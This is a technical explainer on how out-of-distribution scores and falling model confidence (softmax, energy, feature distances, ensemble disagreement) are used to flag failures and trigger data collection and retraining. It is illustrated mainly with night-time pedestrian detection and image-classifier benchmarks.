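# Out-of-distribution inputs and falling confidence as triggers for retraining and data collection

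## What the warning signals are and how they feed back into training

A machine-learning model learns its task from a fixed training set of examples. After release, it receives inputs that nobody chose in advance, and some of its answers will be wrong. Its operators rarely find out at the time, but they can compute quantities that do not require a correct answer, such as how far an input is from the training data or how much probability the model assigns to its own output. They treat a large distance or a low probability as a warning signal, and use these signals to decide which cases to save, which saved cases to pay someone to label, and when to retrain the model.

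A pedestrian detector is software that draws a box around each person in a car's camera images. A detector trained mostly on daytime images receives less familiar ones when winter comes and people drive home in the dark. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of darkness on EuroCity Persons, a collection of 47,300 street images from 31 European cities. It used the log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians a detector fails to find, averaged over nine settings that allow between one false box per hundred images and one per image. Pedestron, a daytime detector, missed 14% by day and 20% by night.

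### From a score to a new model

The loop that would repair this detector starts with software on the car, which scores each frame for unfamiliarity or uncertainty, then flags and saves those whose score crosses a threshold. A fleet produces far more flagged frames than people can review, so engineers select some, and annotators draw a box round every person in them, including those the detector missed. The engineers retrain the detector with these images added and test it by day as well as by night, since improving detection at night can worsen it in daylight. They then redeploy the detector, and the software scores new frames against a training set that now includes night images.

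George and colleagues provide evidence for the later steps. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on 4,000 labelled night images brought Pedestron's night miss rate from 20% back down to 14%, and that of a detector from the YOLO family from 19% to 16%. But they started from a ready-made set of night images, so their work does not show whether any score would have picked those images out of a week's driving. They tested the fine-tuned detectors only at night.

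### Why the signals have to be indirect

A label is the correct answer attached to an example, and labels are scarce in deployment. Some arrive late. For a hospital model that predicts complications, the correct answer is known only after the patient's outcome is clear. Others are expensive. George and colleagues describe night images as costly to collect and annotate, and most of their work is aimed at avoiding that expense. They converted 4,266 labelled daytime images into synthetic night scenes, kept the original bounding boxes, and then needed only about 850 real night images to bring Pedestron to the same 14%.

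Often the label never comes. If the detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, nobody records a mistake. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) use the term "silent failure" for cases where the detector returns an empty result although a person is there. An empty result contains no detection to check, so a monitor has to use the image or the activity inside the network.

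### Inputs like and unlike the training data

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same data source as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. OOD inputs can differ from the training data in two main ways.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking each input to its correct answer does not (p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a change from day to night, where a person in the dark is still a person. Under semantic shift, some inputs belong to classes the model was never taught. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fox shown to a classifier that can only answer "dog" or "cat". Both surveys also use "semantic shift" for a change in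 what an existing label means. More labelled night images help with the covariate shift in the first example, but the fox requires someone to add a class.

A shift in the inputs does not always do harm. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on pictures of fog, rain, snow and night from a second collection. Their accuracy score, which accounts for both finding objects and placing the boxes well, fell by at most 3% in fog but by 50% to 63% at night. The fog and night pictures come from the same collection, so the change of dataset alone cannot explain this difference. For people alone, the score fell by 9% to 13% in fog and 35% to 49% at night. A shift that looks benign on average can therefore still reduce accuracy for the class an operator cares about most.

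There is no agreed border between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs either. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The definition doesn't specify the step at which the photographs stop being in-distribution.

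### Confidence, and what it means for it to collapse

Confidence is the probability a model gives to its own answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of disagreement is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

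ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answered 57% of 600 multiple-choice questions correctly with a mean confidence of 96%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39, nearly all of it from overconfidence.

Confidence scores can fail to show that an object detector is missing more objects. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLOv8m found 54% of the people in clear daylight and 32% at night, but its calibration error improved slightly, from 0.020 to 0.014. Calibration error covers only the boxes the detector drew. A person without a box has no confidence score, so missing that person doesn't lower the average confidence.

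"Confidence collapse" has no settled definition. *Explicit Uncertainty Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction* (2025) describes a separate confidence score that shrinks to zero for every example during training, however small the error, because the training objective rewards the shrinking. This is a defect of the objective and doesn't indicate whether the inputs have changed. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns models for tabular data, defines a measure closer to what an operator needs, mean confidence on reference data minus mean confidence on live data. It measures confidence as the probability of the correct label on reference data and the probability of the chosen answer on live data, where labels are missing. Here, confidence collapse means a marked fall in confidence below its level on reference data, either on one input or averaged over a period.

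In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector trained without fog made no confident correct detections from about the fourth level of artificial fog onward, though the boxes that remained were still accurately placed. Operators normally keep only boxes above a fixed confidence threshold, so this kind of fall in confidence leads to missed objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines using a separate threshold for each kind of weather, and how many false boxes would come with the recovered objects.

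The size of a drop in confidence is a poor gauge of how much accuracy has fallen. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares two shifts that reduced an image classifier's accuracy by the same amount. Confidence fell by 17.3 points when the images were visibly corrupted, but by only 9.9 when they showed unseen subtypes of the model's existing classes.

Two other kinds of collapse have similar names but differ from this one. Model collapse, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it, is the decline of generative models as developers train each generation increasingly on output from earlier ones. *Position* (2025) counts at least eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. The second kind is a loss of variety during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned reward. *Reward Modeling for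 Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this diversity collapse. Engineers track it through entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words. In one run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the model stopped exploring alternatives. Entropy can also fall because the model has settled on something useful, so *Long-MDR* (2026) diagnoses collapse only when the reward has also stopped rising.

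In these two settings, the danger is usually rising confidence. When Sumit and colleagues fine-tuned their language model on its own answers for five rounds, its confidence rose while its accuracy barely changed, so an alarm for falling confidence would not have gone off.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the answer right or wrong. All four combinations occur on the road.

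| Input | Answer | Example | A perfect OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | A person crosses at noon; the detector draws a box | Silent, correctly |
| Familiar | Wrong | A parked van half hides a person at noon; no box | Silent, and the failure passes |
| Unfamiliar | Right | A person stands under a street lamp at night; box | Alarm over a good answer |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | A person in dark clothes walks an unlit road; no box | Alarm, correctly |

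An OOD detector tries to flag the lower two rows, but the operator wants to flag the second and fourth, where the model is wrong. Guérin and colleagues call the operator's task out-of-model-scope detection, a model's scope being the set of inputs it gets right. To test how well perfect OOD detection would do this task, they simulated a perfect detector for 27 OOD datasets and two networks. This is possible on a benchmark because the experimenter knows where each image came from. On images of novel classes, where the method should do best, the simulated detector typically still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more on images with altered brightness or blur and on deliberate attacks, and there it also rejected many correct answers.

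The second row matters more when the model makes many errors on familiar inputs. A network with 94% accuracy on familiar images makes few, but YOLOv8m missed 46% of the people in clear daylight images from the same dataset that Mahin and colleagues had trained it on. Those frames are in-distribution, so an OOD detector is not designed to flag them.

### Reading a detector's numbers

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 frames. In 100 of them the pedestrian detector missed someone.

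| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed someone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found everyone | 90 | 810 | 900 |

If a monitor checks 1,000 frames, 100 of which are real failures, it might raise an alarm on 80 of the failures and 90 of the harmless frames. Its true positive rate, the share of real failures that raise an alarm, is then 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless frames that raise an alarm, is 10%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real failures, is 80 of 170, or 47%. So even with rates that look good, most of the monitor's alarms are false, and at the same rates precision drops further when failures are rarer.

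All three figures change with the threshold, whereas the AUROC does not depend on one. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUROC is useful for comparing methods but insufficient for running one, because a real alarm needs a threshold. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend stating a requirement as a given false positive rate at a given true positive rate.

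The meaning of an AUROC depends on what counted as a positive case. In most OOD research, it is an image from another dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues instead counted images in which the detector had missed at least one person. On 2,693 everyday photographs, three established OOD methods scored between 0.525 and 0.543, where chance is 0.5. A monitor they had trained on images labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to the detector's actual misses scored 0.929. The OOD methods had never been given examples of failure, but most operators would install them that way too. Unfamiliarity predicts error better when the inputs really are unusual. On cartoons, sketches, bad weather and other unfamiliar styles, the best of the three OOD methods rose to 0.689 on average, while the trained monitor fell to 0.803.

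### One signal, three uses

The same score can support three decisions, and they tolerate different mistakes.

The most urgent response to a warning signal is to withhold the answer immediately, so that the car slows down or a person takes over. A missed warning can injure someone, while a false alarm causes a needless stop. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor raised the share of people found from 64.3% to 84.5% among the images it accepted. It did this without finding any more people, because it passed the doubtful images on for something else to handle. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that as covariate shift grows, withholding low-confidence answers becomes less and less effective at leaving only the easy cases. Operators therefore get less protection from it just when they need it.

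The threshold for collecting a case for later labelling can be lower, because a false alarm wastes only a little storage and perhaps some minutes of an annotator's time. Missing a failure is worse, because it stays out of the new training set and the next model may well repeat it.

The decision to retrain should be based on a stream of inputs, so one dark tunnel does not justify it. A wrong decision here also has the most serious consequences of the three. Hodge and colleagues point out that a change in the operating environment can mean retraining the OOD detector along with the model, and reopening the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to operate.

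## Scoring a single input for unfamiliarity and doubt

Every warning signal starts as a score for one input. The score can come from the model's final output, its internal activity, or disagreement among several models. Each method is easiest to explain with an image classifier, which gives a probability to each class in a fixed list and picks one.

### Scores from the output

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities that add up to one:

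pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The simplest score is the model's confidence, which is the largest probability it assigns to any class (the maximum softmax probability). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used it to detect both wrong answers and OOD inputs, and researchers still compare later methods against it. The paper also cautions that this probability is misleading on its own. It is more useful for ranking inputs than for estimating the chance that an answer is right.

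Entropy takes in the whole list of probabilities:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally probable. If the top class has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats when one other class has the remaining 0.5, but 2.65 nats when fifty other classes have 0.01 each, although the confidence is the same in both cases.

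Both scores ignore the overall size of the logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. In its basic form the energy of an input is

E(x) = −ln Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

and a higher energy means a less familiar input. Three sets of logits show the difference.

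| Logits | Top probability | Entropy (nats) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 5 | 0.976 | 0.13 | −10.02 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 0.13 | −5.02 |
| 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.02 | −2.18 |

Confidence and entropy cannot distinguish the top two rows, but the second is less familiar by its energy score. The last row is the most doubtful by all three scores.

Liu and colleagues explain the gap by showing that the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. On familiar inputs the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two partly cancel when added. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

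With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, 51% of the images across six OOD collections also passed using softmax confidence, compared with 33% using energy. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 with energy, and it fell on two of the six collections. The theory also has a gap, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't force familiar inputs to have large logits. Networks often produce large logits for them anyway, but a different training recipe can weaken this pattern.

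### Distance from the training data

Just before computing the logits, a classifier represents each input as a long list of numbers, called its features. Images that the network treats alike have similar features, so an operator with access to these features can measure how far a new input lies from the training set.

The Mahalanobis distance does this with a summary of each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training images through the finished network, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and compute one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around those means. For a new input with features z, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

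D(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix rescales each direction by its normal spread. If familiar features vary by about 10 along one direction and by 1 along another, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the score along the first and 25 along the second. With a network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, and again with 95% of familiar images passing, Lee and colleagues' method caught 90.9% of images from a collection of scenes, while ODIN, an earlier method that adjusts the softmax probabilities, caught 45.6%. Their method also lets an engineer add a new class without retraining the network, by adding the class's mean and updating the covariance.

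The formula assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption statistically and rejected it. Their alternative drops the summary and keeps the training features themselves. It scales every feature vector to length one, measures the distance from the new input's vector z to each stored vector, and takes the distance to the k-th closest:

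r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The value of k was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Scaling the feature vectors is essential because familiar images tend to have longer ones, which can lie far apart merely because of their length. Without scaling, the share of OOD images that passed as familiar was 61 percentage points higher.

On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance barely beat chance, with an average AUROC of 0.55 over four OOD collections. The nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.84 on the same network, compared with 0.82 for softmax confidence and 0.86 for energy. It scored 0.97 on close-up textures but only 0.74 on photographs of places, where softmax confidence scored 0.80. When Sun and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class together, the nearest-neighbour average rose to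 0.91. How well a distance score works therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained.

### Disagreement and the two kinds of doubt

A single network can be confident on inputs far from its training data, where no example corrected its predictions. Several networks trained separately tend to agree where the training data constrain their predictions, and can differ elsewhere. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) turned this into a practical method for estimating uncertainty. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for such estimates, trains ten copies of a model with different starting weights and random batches of training data, then averages their probabilities.

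*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard measure of disagreement for an ensemble of M members, the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Here p̄ is the averaged prediction and pₘ is the prediction of member m. The first term is the total doubt, and the second is the average doubt in the members' individual predictions. The difference is how much one would learn about the answer from being told which member to believe.

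Suppose an ensemble has to decide whether a shape at the roadside is a person.

| Members' probability of "person" | Total doubt (nats) | Members' average doubt | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| All 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The averaged probability is 0.5 in the first two rows, so their confidence and entropy scores are the same. In the first row, every member gives a probability near 0.5, perhaps because the image is blurred. In the second, each member is confident, but they split evenly, so half of them must be wrong.

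The two kinds of uncertainty are usually called aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data and remains even with more training examples, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more examples can supply. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates them with a weather forecaster. She may be sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% but have too little data to trust that estimate. An operator deciding what to label would want to know which kind is present, since labelling another hundred blurred shapes may teach the model little.

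The formula separates the two less cleanly than it appears to in the table. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists properties that a measure of missing knowledge should have but mutual information lacks, such as reaching its maximum under complete ignorance. An ensemble whose members spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1 is a natural picture of knowing nothing, yet its mutual information is only 0.19 nats, compared with 0.64 for the two confident camps. The same paper cites evidence that existing estimators of missing knowledge perform close to chance when the data are ambiguous.

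Part of the reason is that total doubt cannot exceed ln K, so greater doubt within the individual members leaves less room for disagreement between them. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) maps which pairs of values a finite ensemble can reach. It connects these limits to epistemic uncertainty collapse, in which the estimate of missing knowledge shrinks even though the training data are still inadequate. It also cites work in which measures meant for missing knowledge responded to disagreement among human annotators.

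Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a broad range of estimators on ImageNet and found that none gave separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in practice. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a rank correlation of at least 0.88 between the two estimates on CIFAR-10. It also describes the counter-argument that when noisy images are also the hard ones to learn, two accurate estimates should rise and fall together, so the correlation doesn't prove failure. On the stricter test proposed with this argument, deep ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best, but still imperfectly.

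High mutual information is therefore a fair reason to suspect missing knowledge, but a low value is only weak evidence against it, because an ensemble whose members all learned the same mistake matches the last row of the table.

### What the comparisons found

Most of these methods were introduced with evidence that they beat softmax confidence, but broader comparisons have been less favorable. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested a range of scores on six image collections. They used convolutional classifiers, which build up an image from local patterns, and vision transformer classifiers, which relate patches of the image to one another. The test images included ordinary and corrupted images, unseen subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. They judged each score by the error rate among the answers it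 let through, averaged over all thresholds, so the measure counts actual failures.

Softmax confidence performed best overall, either plain or averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. It ranked at or near the top in every setting except new classes. For a vision transformer tested on unseen subtypes in CIFAR-100, the average error rate was 7.0% with softmax confidence and 15.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on images from a dataset with other classes, softmax confidence did worse, at 20.8% against 18.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. Mutual information, computed from the same 50 runs, had no advantage on new classes, where missing knowledge should matter most.

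Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical fault that makes softmax confidence look worse than it is. When the top logit exceeds the others by about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1, so all such answers get the same confidence score. This happened to 82% of the vision transformer's answers on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.86 to 0.95.

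In a later comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) examined how the best choice of score changes with the distance of the shift. They ran 22 scores on networks trained on four collections of small images. They sorted the OOD collections into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. For each setting, they identified the group of scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

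Scores based on the predicted probabilities were best at detecting wrong answers on familiar images, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. On convolutional networks, energy and the largest raw logit worked best for near shifts, while scores based on the geometry of the features worked best as the shift grew. On vision transformers, the best scores for middle and far shifts mostly measured how badly a compressed summary of the training features reconstructs the new input's features.

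Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which score would work best from the trained network alone, using eight measurements of how tightly its features cluster by class. They fitted a predictor on one family of convolutional networks and used it to choose a shortlist of about eight scores for another family. The gap between the best score on that shortlist and the true best was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. On 47 ImageNet models, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well, so the method is not yet a general tool.

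In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), more accurate classifiers were not consistently better at detecting OOD inputs. The study tested 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, using eight OOD collections. All the versions were trained on ImageNet, but with different recipes. Detection improved with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38) up to 76%, the accuracy of the original recipe. Above that, it declined slightly (−0.08), and the correlation across all models was close to zero (0.04).

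Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training recipes that blend images together or otherwise regularise strongly. These recipes raise accuracy but narrow the range of the largest logits, so the logits for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. The pairing of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Several detectors performed best or nearly best with the original recipe, which suggests their designers had tuned them to it. An operator who retrains with a new recipe may therefore have to choose the detector again.

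Their data also help explain why the results favour softmax confidence in one study but not in another. They split the familiar images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and computed an AUROC for each comparison. GRAM, the third detector below, compares statistics from many layers of the network with their values on training data.

| Score | Right vs wrong, familiar images | Right familiar vs OOD | Wrong familiar vs OOD |
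|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images but doesn't indicate whether the classifier got a familiar image wrong. Softmax confidence tends to give similar scores to unfamiliar images and to familiar ones that the classifier got wrong, which is a fault when detecting OOD inputs but an advantage when flagging failures. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many OOD methods make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Their finding is part of a wider objection that such scores measure the wrong thing.

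### When the answer is a number

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a temperature or an angle, so it has no class probabilities. The usual substitute is the spread of predictions across an ensemble or something similar. *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023) shows that this spread can mislead. Its example is a curve that equals x² except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it is 20 lower. The model had no training points in part of that dip, and its predictions there were well off the true curve even though its uncertainty was low.

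They divide unfamiliar inputs into two kinds. An out-of-support input comes from the same space of possible inputs as the training data, but from a part the training set never covered, such as a new combination of familiar features. An out-of-distribution input, in their narrower sense of the term, lies outside that space. A model may extrapolate well to an out-of-support input or fail badly, and you can't tell which from uncertainty alone.

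PAGER therefore computes two scores from one network, using a technique called anchoring. During training, the network receives each input x as a random training example r, the anchor, together with the difference x − r, and has to give the right answer for x whichever anchor it gets. At test time, PAGER runs the same input with several anchors and uses the standard deviation of the predictions as the uncertainty.

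The second score reverses the roles by using the new input as the anchor and having the network predict the known values of about a hundred training examples. The largest error measures non-conformity, or how badly the new input fits the relationship in the training data. PAGER then divides each score's values into the lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter, and combines these groups into four levels.

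| | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | In-distribution | Low risk |
| Moderate uncertainty | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High uncertainty | Moderate risk | High risk |

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested PAGER on models trained without target values from a middle band. They counted misses as the share of inputs in the two safest levels whose errors were among the worst fifth. On a dataset about airfoils, PAGER's miss rate was 0.75%, against 8.8% for DEUP, which trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. On drug-target interactions, it was 9.3% against 16.5%. DEUP did better on one synthetic function, with a miss rate of 9.3% against PAGER's 10.9%. When the task was to estimate how far an image had been rotated, using both scores gave a miss rate of 10.4%, against at least 13.2% for either score alone.

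PAGER took 1.55 seconds to score 1,000 inputs, compared with 18.2 for DEUP. A variant of its non-conformity score that better separates moderate from high risk took 40.9 seconds. The cut-offs between levels are quartiles of the test set, so some inputs will be rated highly uncertain even when nothing has changed. A live system therefore needs thresholds taken from reference data. LLNL, the US national laboratory in Livermore where much of the work took place, describes one intended use, in which a fast learned model replaces part of a physics simulation. When PAGER detects a failure, the simulation runs the full physics code for that time step.

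### Choosing a score

The choice of score depends partly on the operator's access to the model. If a classifier runs behind a service that returns only probabilities, the operator can compute only confidence and entropy from a single answer. Energy scores require the logits, and distance scores require the features and a pass over the training data.

Sun and colleagues measured computing time on ImageNet. Classifying an image took about 7 milliseconds, and calculating softmax confidence or energy added no noticeable time.

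| Score | What it needs | Extra cost per image | Where the evidence favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Probabilities | Negligible | Errors on familiar or mildly changed inputs |
| Entropy | All class probabilities | Negligible | Much the same cases as confidence |
| Energy | Logits | Negligible | New classes close to the known ones, on convolutional networks |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features, class means, covariance | 29 ms | Some new-class shifts, on suitable features |
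| Nearest-neighbour distance | Features, stored training features | 3 ms, or almost none with 1% of them | Unfamiliar inputs when the training recipe varies |
| Mutual information | Several trained models | Ten models instead of one, for an ensemble of ten | Suspected gaps in the training data |

A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, and computing the Mahalanobis distance would take almost all of that time on that hardware. Storing every ImageNet feature vector for the nearest-neighbour distance takes roughly ten gigabytes, but storing a random 1% of them gave nearly the same results. The Mahalanobis distance needs far less storage. It performs poorly on ImageNet, but scaling the features to a common length partly fixes this. In tests by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the scaled version beat the original in 93% of comparisons with their main convolutional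 network. An ensemble needs the most computing resources to train and use, but a car could save frames to be scored overnight.

The rest of the choice depends on the kind of shift expected. A hospital that replaces a scanner but keeps its list of diagnoses faces a covariate shift, where softmax confidence has the strongest record. A wildlife camera moved to another continent will photograph species that its classifier has no label for, which favours an energy score or a distance. Operators who cannot predict the shift have good reason to record both confidence and a distance, since Krumpl and colleagues' figures show that the two respond to different things, and the distance takes only a few milliseconds to compute.

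## Why these scores miss failures and flag harmless inputs

Confidence and distance scores come from the same network and can both look normal when the network's answer is wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring formulas cannot fix this, because a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool for detecting OOD inputs.

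1. Training adjusts a classifier only to tell its own classes apart, so its features need not capture anything else about an image.
2. A distance score measures whether those features are unusual.
3. A confidence score measures how clearly one of the known labels fits.
4. An image from another source can have ordinary features and clearly fit one label, while a familiar image can have odd features or fit two labels equally well.

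Neither score therefore measures whether an input came from another source. This argument applies most directly to semantic shift. A network trained to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the features it uses to recognise trucks also appear in the dog, because nothing in its training required it to learn that a dog is neither.

### Ordinary features and confident answers

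Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, apparently because whatever separates cats from airplanes and trucks also fits dogs. Using the Mahalanobis distance to separate dogs from familiar images gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it gave real trucks.

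Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. For four ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of OOD images. An operator could not do this without already having the OOD images, yet the linear classifier still could not fully separate the two groups on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any score based on those features. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear rule might separate features that a linear one cannot, but the error does show how much information the network has discarded.

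The features still contain some useful information, but it is hard to find. Keeping only the feature directions that best revealed a given OOD collection raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best directions for one collection made detection worse on others, so the operator would have to know the shift in advance to choose them.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks, then tested whether OOD scores would flag photographs with ink. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black, even though red looks more like the lesions. They attribute this to colour differences lying along directions in which the training features already vary widely, which the Mahalanobis distance discounts.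 To rule out other differences between the photographs, they digitally recoloured the colour charts in some of them. Most of the 40 methods they tested did worse on marks unlike the lesions, and performance dropped more for methods based on features than for those based on confidence.

Low confidence causes false alarms when a familiar image fits several labels. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one labelled object, so low confidence in any single label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used confidence-type scores to distinguish these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The scores also missed unfamiliar images. The networks classified photographs of striped surfaces, which have no ImageNet label, with as much confidence as familiar images, and the scores distinguished the two no better than chance.

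To measure how common such misses are, they tested 14 ImageNet models on three OOD collections, with each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, 66.5% of the OOD images passed when the score was softmax confidence, and over 60% passed when it was energy, entropy or the largest logit. The softmax figure ranged from 45% for the largest model on photographs of plants and animals to 83% for a small network on new classes close to the known ones. The scores carry some information, since OOD images passed less often than familiar ones, but most OOD images usually still passed.

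### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to add a distance score to a confidence score. In Li and colleagues' tests, this helped some models detect photographs of textures but had no clear advantage on the other two collections. If the network represents a dog as a cat, both scores are based on that error.

**Outlier exposure** changes the training instead. The engineer collects images from outside the task and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees them. The training loss becomes

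L = L_familiar + α · L_outlier

where L_familiar is the usual loss on labelled images, L_outlier is smallest when all K classes get equal probability on the outliers, and α sets the balance. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this improved detection for most collections of new classes, though not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also made the classifier worse at its job. On familiar classes photographed in other styles or damaged by noise and blur, accuracy fell by more than 10%. A driver would not want a pedestrian detector that recognises strange objects better but loses people in the rain.

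Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, give a theoretical reason for this cost. They prove a lower bound on a classifier's error under covariate shift:

error ≥ C − √2 · E[L_outlier − ln K]^½ − 2d

Here E averages over images of new classes, C is a constant for the setting, and d measures how differently classifiers of the same type can behave on new classes and on altered images of known ones. The outlier loss cannot go below ln K, its value when the probabilities are even. As training lowers the loss towards ln K, the middle term shrinks and the minimum possible error rises. If d is large, the bound is too low to be useful. Zhang and colleagues expect d to be limited in practice, because new classes are so varied that some will resemble altered images of known ones.

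They also saw accuracy fall by about 15% under slight noise with some leading detection methods. This drop may be avoidable. Their training method measures uncertainty separately for new classes and for altered images, and they report that it improved detection without losing accuracy under noise. An operator considering outlier exposure should therefore test the new model on familiar objects in bad conditions as well as on unfamiliar objects.

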